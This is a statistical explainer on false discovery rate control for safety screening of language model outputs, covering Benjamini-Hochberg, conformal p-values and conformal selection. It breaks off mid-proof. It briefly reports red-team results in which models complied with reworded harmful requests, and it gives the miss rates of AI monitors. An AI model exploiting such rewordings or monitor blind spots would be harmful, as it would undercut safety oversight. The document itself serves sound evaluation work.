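# Controlling the false discovery rate when screening many model outputs for safety: conformal p-values, e-values and dependence

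## Screening many outputs as a multiple-testing problem

False discovery rate control is a branch of statistics for people who run many tests at once and act on the ones that come out positive. A standard example is a drug company that screens thousands of chemicals for a few promising compounds. The company can tolerate some false leads, as long as they don't make up most of its list.

Safety evaluators of large language models have the same problem. An evaluator sends a model m prompts and collects one output for each. An automated judge, often another language model, gives every output a safety score, where a higher score means the output looks less safe. The evaluator flags the outputs with high enough scores. People then read the flagged outputs, or a report just gives their number.

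Most of the outputs that an automated screen flags can be false discoveries. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) reworded 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark into 1,836 variants and gave them to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, looking for cases where a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. A majority vote of three automated classifiers flagged 312 such cases. Three researchers checked them all by hand and confirmed 19 (6.1%), so reporting the raw count would have overstated the confirmed failures about sixteenfold. Not all of the other 293 were classifier errors, because the researchers also rejected a flag when the rewording had lost the request's harmful intent and complying was therefore not a failure.

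### Why a per-output error rate misleads

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and that a detector flags 90% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones. It correctly flags 90 unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 85% of its 585 flags are wrong.

The usual figures for a detector hide this because they divide by the wrong thing. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models, uses two typical ones. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of benign cases that it flags. Neither depends on how common misbehaviour is. The share of flags that are wrong depends on it heavily, as the same detector shows at three different base rates:

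| Unsafe outputs among 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 800 | 720 | 460 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

A developer who tests a detector on a half-safe, half-unsafe benchmark gets the results in the bottom row, while an evaluator who runs it on a mostly well-behaved model gets results like those in the top row.

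Real classifiers show the same drop. The best phishing filter in *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) wrongly flagged only 0.6% of legitimate messages. On a test set where about half the messages were phishing or spam, 99.4% of its flags were right. When the researchers reduced the bad messages to 2% of the total, that fell to 77.6%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell from an agent's early steps that it is heading for an unethical act. It recomputes its results assuming that 8% of cases are bad, which is roughly the share of malicious queries in real user traffic and stands in for the unknown rate of model misbehaviour. As a monitor, Google's open model Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the unethical cases, but at that base rate about 65% of its flags would be wrong.

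A stricter cutoff would help, but the right cutoff depends on how many outputs are unsafe, which is partly what the evaluator is running the screening to find out. Suppose the evaluator wants at most 10% of flags to be wrong. In the top row of the table, if the screening still catches 90 unsafe outputs, this target allows 10 wrong flags, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. In the bottom row, the same target allows 500 wrong flags, a false positive rate of 10%.

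### Null hypotheses, p-values and the false discovery rate

Screening m outputs means running m hypothesis tests, one per output. Each test's null hypothesis is that the output is safe, and flagging the output rejects that hypothesis. A p-value measures the evidence against the null hypothesis. As Hemerik (2026) states in *Multiple Testing*, a p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below t with probability at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. A safe output therefore has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or less. One way to turn a judge's raw score into a p-value is to rank it among the scores of outputs known to be safe, which gives a conformal p-value.

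A p-value is not the probability that the output is safe. Valid p-values alone don't fix the base-rate problem, because flagging every output with a p-value below 0.05 is the same as using a detector with a 5% false positive rate.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, sorted the results of m tests into a table of counts. With safe and unsafe outputs in place of their true and false null hypotheses, it reads:

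| | Not flagged | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (null true) | U | V | m₀ |
| Unsafe (null false) | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

The evaluator sees R, the number of flags, but not V, the number of wrong flags. The proportion of true nulls is π₀ = m₀/m, which is 0.99 in the example with 100 unsafe outputs. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the share of flags in one screening run that are wrong, and it counts as 0 if there are no flags. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of the FDP over repetitions of the whole procedure. Power is the expected value of S/(m − m₀), the share of unsafe outputs that get a flag. Moshood and colleagues could calculate an FDP for their run only because people checked every flag. The FDP was 293/312, or 94%, if a flag on a request that had lost its harmful intent counts as wrong.

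Benjamini and Hochberg had a reason to control the average FDP rather than the FDP itself, and to count the FDP as 0 when nothing is flagged. If all of a model's outputs are safe, a single flag makes the FDP equal to 1, so no procedure that ever flags anything can keep it lower in every run. Averaging only over the runs that produce flags doesn't help, because the FDP is 1 in all of them. But a procedure can make such runs rare, and this lowers the FDR because runs without flags count as 0.

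The FDR falls between two older error rates in strictness. The per-test false positive rate is looser because it ignores the number of tests. The familywise error rate, the probability of wrongly flagging at least one output, is stricter. If all m outputs are safe, their p-values are independent and uniformly distributed, and the evaluator flags every output with a p-value of at most α, the familywise error rate is 1 − (1 − α)^m. For 100 outputs and α = 0.05, it is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below α by flagging only outputs with p-values of at most α/m. With 10,000 outputs and α = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.00001, and few unsafe outputs may have p-values that low.

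The FDR can never exceed the familywise error rate, since the FDP is at most 1 and is 0 in any run without a wrong flag. When every output is safe, the two rates are equal, so a procedure that holds the FDR at 0.1 will flag anything with probability at most 0.1. When some outputs are unsafe, controlling the FDR is a weaker requirement than controlling the familywise error rate, which can allow a procedure to flag more outputs.

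The choice between the two error rates depends on the consequences of a wrong flag. If one flag is enough to block a model's release, it seems right to control the chance of any wrong flag. If the flags go to a team of human reviewers, a few wrong ones do little harm, and the concern is the one Benjamini and Hochberg raised about screening in general: "too large a fraction of false leads would burden the second phase".

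### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg also gave a procedure for controlling the FDR, now called the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). BH sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most αk/m. It then flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values, or nothing if no such k exists.

Take ten outputs and α = 0.1, so that the cutoffs go up in steps of 0.01:

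| Rank k | p-value | Cutoff αk/m | At or below the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.10 | no |

The largest k that works is 5, so BH flags five outputs. Bonferroni, with its single cutoff of 0.01, would flag two. BH uses the largest k that works, even if a smaller k fails. If the fourth p-value had been 0.045, above its cutoff of 0.04, BH would still have flagged all five outputs, because the fifth p-value passes.

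Benjamini and Hochberg explain the rationale for the cutoffs. If the evaluator flags every p-value at or below t, the expected number of wrong flags is at most mt. Dividing this bound by the number of flags made gives a rough, pessimistic estimate of the share that are wrong. BH picks the cutoff that gives the most flags while keeping this estimate at or below α. In the example, a cutoff of 0.05 produces five flags, of which at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 are wrong on average, so the estimate is 0.5/5, or exactly 0.1.

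BH can be used without knowing the base rate of unsafe outputs, because the p-values determine its cutoff. If BH flags 100 of 10,000 outputs at α = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.1 × 100/10,000 = 0.001, the same 0.1% false positive rate required in the top row of the base-rate table. If it flags 5,000, the cutoff is 0.05.

### The 1995 guarantee

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the p-values are independent, BH keeps the FDR at most π₀α, which is no greater than the target α. This holds for any number of unsafe outputs and any distribution of their p-values. Hemerik gives a short proof for the simplest case, where the p-values of safe outputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other and of the p-values of unsafe outputs. The FDR is then exactly π₀α.

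Let R(t) be the number of outputs with a p-value of at most t, and V(t) the number of safe ones among them. BH flags every output with a p-value of at most t\*, the largest t for which mt/R(t) is at most α (with R(t) counted as 1 if it is 0). At t\* the ratio equals α exactly, so R(t\*) = mt\*/α.

As t decreases from 1 towards 0, a safe output's p-value that lies below t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t, so it lies below some smaller s with probability s/t. The expected later value of V(t)/t is therefore always its present value, which makes the ratio a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. The decrease stops at t\*, and the decision to stop there depends only on the p-values t has already passed and the number still below it. The optional stopping theorem states that a stopping rule of this kind cannot change the average result of a fair game, so the expected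 value of V(t\*)/t\* equals the ratio's starting value, V(1)/1 = m₀.

The rest is substitution. The FDP is V(t\*)/R(t\*), which equals (α/m) × V(t\*)/t\*. Its expected value is (α/m) × m₀ = π₀α.

The argument uses independence in the sliding step. A safe output's p-value has to be uniform below t no matter where the other p-values fell, and that fails if, for instance, safe outputs tend to get small p-values together. The p-values of unsafe outputs, however, can depend on each other in any way, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out.

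Because π₀α is below α, BH is stricter than it needs to be. This hardly matters when evaluating a mostly safe model, because with 1% unsafe outputs and α = 0.1 the true FDR is at most 0.099. For a set of hostile prompts where half the outputs are unsafe, the FDR is at most 0.05, half of what α allows. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, uses some of the remaining allowance in a variant that never flags fewer cases than BH. On one well-known data set of 4,919 tests, at α = 0.05, the variant made 1,412 discoveries and BH made 1,340. Goeman still considers BH the main method for controlling the FDR, more than thirty years after its introduction.

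### What the guarantee leaves open

Controlling the FDR limits the expected share of flags that are wrong, but not the number of unsafe outputs that go unflagged. An evaluator who never flags anything has an FDR of zero. In *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 made essentially no wrong flags at the 8% base rate but missed 31% of the unethical cases.

How much a screening catches depends on the score. BH can have much more power than Bonferroni. In one of Benjamini and Hochberg's simulations, with 32 null hypotheses that were all false, Bonferroni rejected 42% of them and BH rejected 65%. But both use the same ranking of p-values, and neither can distinguish safe from unsafe outputs that the judge scored alike. Bista and colleagues had this problem when they used GPT-4o to detect phishing. Its scores took only ten distinct values, and when they calibrated it to wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate email,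 the share of bad messages it caught fell from 89% to 56%. They controlled the false positive rate rather than the FDR, but a strict FDR target would have the same problem. A short list of flags can therefore result from either a safe model or a weak judge, and an FDR guarantee doesn't help distinguish the two.

The p-values in a real evaluation are also seldom independent. The 1,836 prompts of Moshood and colleagues derive from at most 87 of their original requests, an average of more than 20 per request, so a classifier that mislabels one rewording may well mislabel others of the same request. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that even with unrelated prompts, p-values become dependent when the evaluator ranks every output against the same calibration set, the held-out outputs with known labels. Statisticians have known since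 2001 that BH still controls the false discovery rate under one kind of positive dependence, called PRDS. An evaluator therefore needs to know which dependencies in a safety evaluation are of that kind, and what can still be guaranteed under the others.

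## From a safety score to a conformal p-value

BH works on p-values, but an automated judge produces scores. A score of 0.8 means little by itself, because safe outputs may reach 0.8 often with one judge and almost never with another. The evaluator can find out how often by having the same judge score a calibration set of held-out outputs that people have labelled safe, then seeing where the new output's score ranks among theirs.

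With n calibration outputs, the conformal p-value of a new output is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Take nine safe calibration outputs with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Four new outputs would get these p-values:

| New score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
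| 0.80 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| 0.30 | 5 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 9 | 10/10 = 1 |

The p-values depend only on the order of the scores, so the judge's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Even a bad judge produces valid p-values, but it fails to produce small ones for unsafe outputs.

### Exchangeability and the validity proof

The p-value is valid if the new output, when safe, is exchangeable with the calibration outputs. Observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, and so do random draws without replacement from a finite pool, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out. An evaluator who picks outputs at random from a log and has people label some of them is drawing without replacement. Outputs that come in groups, such as rewordings of one prompt, need more care.

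To prove validity, suppose the new output is safe and add it to the list of n calibration outputs. The numerator of the p-value is the number of outputs in this list that score at least as high as the new one, including the new one itself. The p-value is therefore at most t exactly when that number is at most k, where k is t(n + 1) rounded down.

We call an output in the list extreme if at most k outputs, itself included, score at least as high as it does. At most k outputs can be extreme, because all of them score at least as high as the lowest-scoring extreme output, and by definition at most k outputs do that. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be extreme, so the probability that the new output is extreme is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most t.

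Without ties, exactly k outputs are extreme, and the p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. Ties can only make small p-values less likely.

Without the 1 in the numerator, a safe output that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of 0, and the evaluator would flag it however strict the target. With 99 calibration outputs and no ties, that would happen to one safe output in a hundred. Angelopoulos and colleagues recount that statisticians often left the 1 out of permutation tests, which include the conformal test as a special case, until Phipson and Smyth pointed out in 2010 how badly this can inflate the error rate.

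The proof also requires the judge to stay fixed. If the evaluator adjusts the judge's prompt until the calibration outputs get low scores, their scores are no longer comparable with those of new outputs. The probability in the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so an evaluator with an unlucky set can get p-values that are systematically too small, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) stress in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*.

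### Tied scores in ConformalGuard

Language models used as judges tend to give round numbers, so ties are common. In the phishing experiments of Bista and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o used 10. The researchers chose a cutoff for Claude on a validation set, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, but it flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails in the test set. Recalibrating the scores with two standard methods, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, led to the same decisions, because neither can separate emails that share a score.

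They then computed conformal p-values from 2,000 legitimate emails and flagged every email with a p-value of at most 0.01. Claude's false positive rate fell from 0.040 to 0.008, within the target, and the share of bad messages it caught fell from 0.938 to 0.875. Because the p-values came from the same coarse scores, the method could only move the cutoff from one score to the next. Raising the permitted rate from 1% to 5% changed nothing for Claude.

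One remedy is to break ties at random. If G calibration scores are higher than the new score and E are equal to it, the randomised p-value is (G + U(E + 1))/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The output that scored 0.30 in the example has three calibration scores above it and two equal to it, so its p-value would fall between 0.3 and 0.6 instead of being 0.6. For GPT-4o, random tie-breaking raised the share of bad messages caught from 56% to 80%. But 17% of decisions then depended on the random number, which is hard to explain to someone whose message was blocked.

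A finer score catches more bad messages at a similar false positive rate. When Bista and colleagues sampled GPT-4o's answers with some randomness and averaged three runs, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 for a single run to 105, and the share of bad messages caught rose from 29% to 73%. The false positive rate was about 0.5% in both cases.

*ConformalGuard* also shows that the false-positive rate can exceed its target when exchangeability fails. After calibration on one public email collection, a filter based on BERT, a small language model, wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another, against a target of 1%.

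Even where it holds, this guarantee limits only the false positive rate, not the FDR. If 2% of emails were bad, about 31% of the flags at Claude's conformal cutoff would be wrong. To limit that share, the evaluator has to run BH on the p-values, and BH has to remain valid under the dependence that a shared calibration set creates.

### Unlike the reference outputs, or unsafe?

The only fact the proof used about the null hypothesis is that, when it is true, the new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs. The choice of calibration set therefore determines which null hypothesis the evaluator is actually testing.

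Bates and colleagues study outlier detection, where the null hypothesis is that a new observation comes from the same distribution as a reference set. An outlier in this sense need not be harmful. Suppose all the reference outputs are in English, and the model answers a harmless question with a safe reply in Welsh that the judge scores as suspicious. Flagging the reply is a correct discovery under the outlier null, because it differs from the reference outputs, but a false discovery under the null that the output is safe.

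The difference can be large. Suppose a screening flags 60 unsafe outputs, 35 harmless Welsh ones and 5 harmless English ones. The FDP is 5% if a flag counts as correct when the output is an outlier, and 40% if the output has to be unsafe. An FDR guarantee based on the English reference set applies only to the first definition.

The evaluator can close this gap by having people label a random sample of the kind of outputs being screened, then using the safe ones for calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ranking a new output within such a subset gives a valid p-value if that output also belongs in the subset. Harmless Welsh answers then make up about the same share of the calibration set as of the safe outputs under test. But validity holds only on average over safe outputs, so Welsh answers may still get far more than their share of the wrong flags.

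### Reversing the null to certify outputs

Sometimes the evaluator wants a list of outputs that are safe to release. Releasing whatever goes unflagged won't do, because an FDR guarantee on the flags doesn't cover the unsafe outputs that the screening missed. The solution is to reverse the null hypothesis:

| | Flagging unsafe outputs | Certifying outputs for release |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The output is safe | The output is unsafe |
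| Calibration outputs to rank against | Safe ones | Unsafe ones |
| A small p-value | Few safe outputs look this unsafe | Few unsafe outputs look this safe |
| False discovery | A safe output flagged | An unsafe output released |
| Result of a weak judge | Unsafe outputs go unflagged | Safe outputs stay unreleased |

*SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses the reversed null for medical records. A model fills in missing laboratory results, and the null hypothesis for each filled-in value is that its error is clinically unacceptable. The method ranks the value's risk score against those of calibration values that had such errors, then uses BH to select which values to show doctors.

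### Conformal selection

In textbook testing, a null hypothesis is a fixed fact about the world, but whether a model's next output is unsafe is a random event that may be related to the score in unknown ways. Jin and Candès (2022) developed conformal selection for this case in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*. Their examples were choosing job applicants and drug compounds whose outcomes are not yet known.

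They first showed that ordinary conformal prediction isn't enough. It produces a set of possible labels for each case and guarantees that the set contains the true label with, say, 90% probability. In a data set of molecules where 3% were active against HIV, about 80% of the molecules whose set contained only "active" were inactive. With a 99% guarantee, more than 35% were still inactive. This is the base-rate problem again, because the guarantee averages over all molecules and the selected ones are a small and unusual group.

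For certifying outputs, conformal selection starts from a random calibration sample with both safe and unsafe outputs in it. With yes-or-no labels, the version that Jin and Candès recommend leads to this p-value (leaving ties aside):

p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration outputs that look at least as safe as the new one) / (n + 1)

Here n is the size of the whole calibration set, including the safe outputs. The evaluator then runs BH on the p-values and releases the outputs that BH selects.

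For this p-value, the probability that the output is unsafe *and* has p ≤ t is at most t. The proof is the earlier counting argument with one change. If the new output is unsafe, the numerator counts the unsafe outputs in the combined list that look at least as safe as it does. At most k outputs in the list can be unsafe and have a count of k or less, and each of the n + 1 positions is equally likely to hold one of them.

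This is weaker than ordinary validity. Suppose 99 of 999 calibration outputs are unsafe. Then every p-value, including that of an unsafe output, is at most (1 + 99)/1,000 = 0.1. But the weaker property still implies that, among m new outputs, the expected number that are unsafe and have p ≤ t is at most mt, which is the bound BH requires. Jin and Candès prove that the FDR stays at or below α for any sample size if the calibration and new outputs are independent draws from one distribution or satisfy a suitable form of exchangeability.

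Dividing by n + 1 takes advantage of the base rate. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) instead computes p-values only from calibration cases where the null is true. Here, that would mean ranking against only the 99 unsafe outputs and dividing by 100, which would make every p-value ten times as large and the procedure much more conservative.

If only 1% of a model's outputs are unsafe and α is 0.05, all the p-values will probably be below 0.05, and BH will release everything. That is correct, since releasing everything gives an FDR of 1%. A certification target therefore has no effect unless it is below the share of outputs that are unsafe before screening.

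### Conformal Alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, brought conformal selection to the outputs of large pretrained models. By "aligned" they mean that an output has whatever property the user cares about, which in their experiments is agreement with a reference answer. The null hypothesis is that the output is not aligned. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect outputs for which a reference exists, such as an expert's answer, and label each one aligned or not aligned.
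2. Split them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. On the training set, fit a simple model that predicts the label from information available without a reference, such as the language model's confidence in its answer or how far 20 sampled answers agree.
4. Use the predictions to compute a conformal p-value for each new output.
5. Run BH and release the outputs it selects.

The last two steps amount to choosing a cutoff. As the appendix of *Conformal Alignment* shows, the procedure releases every output whose predicted score is at least t, for the lowest t that satisfies

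(m / (n + 1)) × (1 + unaligned calibration outputs scoring at least t) / (new outputs scoring at least t) ≤ α

The left side estimates the share of released outputs that are not aligned. The calibration set shows how many bad outputs score above t, and the factor m/(n + 1) scales that number to the size of the new batch.

The first experiments used two question-answering data sets, TriviaQA and CoQA, and two older language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat. Gui and colleagues selected from 500 new questions at a time and averaged the results over 500 repetitions. On TriviaQA, the FDR stayed within the target at every level they tried. With a target of 5%, the procedure released about half of LLaMA's correct answers and almost none of the correct answers from OPT, which was wrong about half the time.

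They compared this with a simpler method, which asks the model how likely its answer is to be right and releases the answer if the estimate is at least 95%. This method's FDR exceeded the target because the models were overconfident, and it also released fewer of the correct answers.

In a second experiment, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays. A report counted as aligned if CheXbert, an automatic labelling tool, gave it the same labels as the radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 findings. The FDR again stayed close to the target, and power was lower than in question answering. In both experiments, about 500 labelled examples were enough for useful results.

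Neither experiment used human judgements as labels. An answer to a trivia question counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference text, so the procedure controlled the share of released answers that failed this overlap test. Likewise, when a model judge labels the calibration set for a safety screening, the guarantee applies to the judge's labels. Suppose the judge labels 90 of 100 flagged outputs unsafe, but people would call a fifth of those 90 harmless and agree that the other 10 are harmless. The FDP is then 10% by the judge's labels and 28% by human ones. The gap was far wider in the study by Moshood and colleagues, where people rejected most of the classifiers' flags.

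Using one model for both the scores and the labels is especially risky in certification. If the model can't detect some kind of harm, outputs with that harm will get safe-looking scores, and those in the calibration set will be labelled safe. The procedure will then release harmful outputs, and its error estimate won't reveal the problem. Gui and colleagues note that CheXbert and human readers can disagree, and they suggest using human labels. An evaluator can use human labels and still take the scores from a model, because the guarantee doesn't require accurate scores.

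Later work has extended the method. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) handles outputs that have to meet all of several conditions, or at least one of them. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) applies Conformal Alignment to answers that arrive one after another. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) uses e-values so that users don't have to fix the target error rate in advance.

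Selective prediction, a related line of research, lets a model decline to answer when it is unsure. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes one such method, COIN, which sets its cutoff so that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a limit with high probability. Older methods aim to limit the expected number of wrong answers accepted divided by the expected number accepted. *Conformal Alignment* repeats Benjamini and Hochberg's objection that no method that accepts answers can control this ratio when every answer is wrong.

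### How large the calibration set has to be

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), and this limits what BH can find. To flag k of m outputs, BH needs k p-values of at most αk/m. That is possible only if 1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m, or in other words if n + 1 is at least m/(αk). For 10,000 outputs and α = 0.1, the requirement looks like this:

| Outputs to flag | BH cutoff | Smallest calibration set |
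|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 99,999 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99 |

If a model produced 100 blatantly unsafe outputs and no other suspicious ones, an evaluator with fewer than 999 calibration outputs would flag none of them. Bonferroni would need 99,999 calibration outputs to flag any, however many unsafe outputs there were. Jin and Candès faced this problem when comparing their method with Bonferroni, and cut their test set to 1,000 molecules to make the comparison possible.

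These are minimums. With 999 calibration outputs, all 100 flagged outputs have to score higher than every calibration output. If a single calibration output outscores them, their p-values double to 0.002, and BH would need 200 flags. This could happen if a labeller mistook one unsafe output for safe. The mistake wouldn't cause extra wrong flags, but it could leave no outputs flagged.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, show that m/(αk) is also roughly the calibration set size at which conformal p-values start to work well. They compare BH on conformal p-values with BH on exact p-values, which are computed from the true distribution of safe scores. If the exact version would make at least k correct discoveries with high probability, a calibration set of around this size is enough for the conformal version to get close to its power. When n is much smaller than m,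 no method that uses only the scores and the calibration sample can both control the FDR and match the exact version's power for every distribution of scores. Random tie-breaking does allow p-values below 1/(n + 1), but which top-scoring outputs get them is then random.

In the astronomical survey that Mary and Roquain analyse, the calibration set had about 3.3 million members, as many as there were tests. The astronomers could take it from the image itself, using the dark spots as a reference for the bright ones. A safety evaluator usually has to build a calibration set by paying people to read and label outputs.

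Large calibration sets matter most when unsafe outputs are rare. Gui and colleagues managed with 500 labelled examples, 150 of them for calibration, because most of LLaMA's answers were correct. With 500 new questions and a 5% target, BH had to release at least 67 answers or none, and several hundred were correct. Certifying the outputs of a mostly safe model is similar. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are unsafe and the evaluator wants to release 5,000 with an FDR of at most 0.1%. The evaluator then needs at least 1,999 calibration outputs. Only about 20 of those would be unsafe, and with a set of that size, each released output would have to score as safer than all 20.

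## Why a shared calibration set does not break Benjamini-Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 proof requires independent p-values. The conformal p-values in a screening aren't independent, because they are all ranks among the same n calibration scores. If those scores happen to be low, every new output looks worse by comparison and all the p-values shrink together, even when the outputs are independent of each other. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026) note in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* that this is the long-standing problem of comparing many treatments with one control group.

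BH keeps its guarantee when independent outputs share one calibration set, so the evaluator does not need to make the p-values independent by giving each output its own piece of the set. Mary and Roquain point out that splitting the set this way would greatly reduce power. With 10,000 outputs and a million calibration outputs, each piece would have 100 members and no p-value could be lower than 1/101. BH with α = 0.1 would then flag either no outputs or at least 991.

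### The size of the correlation

Bates and colleagues calculated that the p-values of two safe outputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2) if there are no ties and the two outputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the calibration outputs.

To see why, pool the two new scores with the n calibration scores. All orders of the n + 2 scores are equally likely, and counting them gives

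P(p₁ = p₂ = j/(n + 1)) = 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)) for each j

P(p₁ = j/(n + 1) and p₂ = k/(n + 1)) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) for each j ≠ k

When two p-values share a calibration set, any particular pair of equal values is twice as likely as any particular pair of different values, whereas all pairs would be equally likely if the p-values were independent. The same distribution would result if the second p-value were set equal to the first with probability 1/(n + 2) and drawn independently otherwise, so their correlation is 1/(n + 2). Applying the same function to both p-values, such as the logarithm, doesn't change this correlation.

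With n = 999 calibration outputs, the correlation between two p-values is only about 0.001, but its effect adds up over the roughly 50 million pairs formed by m = 10,000 outputs. If all the outputs are safe, about 100 of them should have p-values of at most 0.01. The standard deviation of that number would be about 10 if the p-values were independent. The shared calibration set multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2), or about 11, which raises the standard deviation to about 33.

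### Positive regression dependence

BH still controls the false discovery rate because the dependence is positive in a strong sense, called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). PRDS is defined using increasing sets. A set A of lists of p-values is increasing if raising any p-value in a list in A gives another list in A. For example, the lists whose p-values are all above 0.2 form an increasing set, and so do the lists with at least three p-values above 0.5.

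The p-values are PRDS on the safe outputs if, for every safe output i and every increasing set A,

P((p₁, …, p_m) ∈ A | p_i = x) never decreases as x increases.

In other words, finding out that a safe output has a larger p-value never makes large p-values less likely overall.

The smallest example has one calibration output and two safe new outputs. A new output gets a p-value of 1/2 if it outscores the calibration output and 1 if it doesn't. The calibration output is equally likely to have the highest, middle or lowest of the three scores, so both p-values are 1, they differ, or both are 1/2, each with probability 1/3. The probability that p₂ = 1 is 1/3 when p₁ = 1/2 and 2/3 when p₁ = 1, so it increases with p₁, as PRDS requires. PRDS would fail if p₂ were always 1 − p₁, because a larger p₁ would then mean a smaller p₂.

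### The theorem for conformal p-values

Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values are PRDS on the safe outputs if the scores have a continuous distribution (so there are no ties) and the safe test outputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data. "Safe" here means drawn from the same distribution as the calibration outputs. The unsafe outputs may depend on one another, but the proof requires them to be independent of the safe outputs and the calibration data. If an unsafe output's score tended to fall when a safe output's score rose, their p-values would move in opposite directions.

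The proof starts by pooling the score of a safe output i with the n calibration scores. Since all n + 1 scores come from one distribution, each score in the sorted list is equally likely to belong to output i. If p_i = k/(n + 1), output i has the kth highest score, and the other n scores form the calibration set. For the same pool, a larger p_i means that output i has a lower score, which leaves higher scores in the calibration set. Higher calibration scores can only raise the p-values of other outputs.

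Suppose the pooled scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and two other outputs score 0.8 and 0.5:

| Score of output i | p_i | Calibration scores | p-value of the output scoring 0.8 | p-value of the output scoring 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/4 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.7 | 2/4 | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.2 | 4/4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

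No p-value falls from one row to the next, so the probability of an increasing set can't fall either. Independence matters because the other two outputs must keep the same scores in every row. If output i's score carried information about theirs, we would expect the other outputs' scores to differ between rows.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' version of the proof shows how weak the dependence is. For a given pooled list, the value of p_i can shift another output's p-value by at most 1/(n + 1), as in the table.

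Bates and colleagues extend the theorem to tied scores, which language-model judges often give, by breaking ties with a separate random number for each new output. Adding a tiny amount of independent noise to every score also removes the ties.

### From PRDS to the false discovery rate

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps the FDR at or below π₀α when the p-values are PRDS on the true nulls. One can prove this by working out how much each safe output adds to the FDR.

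Let R be the number of flags and c_r = αr/m the BH cutoff when R = r. If safe output i gets a flag, it adds 1/R to the FDP. Its contribution to the FDR is the sum over r = 1, …, m of

(1/r) × P(p_i ≤ c_r and R = r) = (1/r) × P(p_i ≤ c_r) × P(R = r | p_i ≤ c_r)

Because p_i is valid, P(p_i ≤ c_r) is at most αr/m. The r cancels, and the contribution is at most

(α/m) × [P(R = 1 | p_i ≤ c₁) + P(R = 2 | p_i ≤ c₂) + … + P(R = m | p_i ≤ c_m)]

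If every term had the same condition, the bracket would be at most 1, since R takes only one value in each run. But the condition gets looser as r grows, so the terms need not add up to 1 or less. To deal with this, write each term as a difference:

P(R = r | p_i ≤ c_r) = P(R ≥ r | p_i ≤ c_r) − P(R ≥ r + 1 | p_i ≤ c_r)

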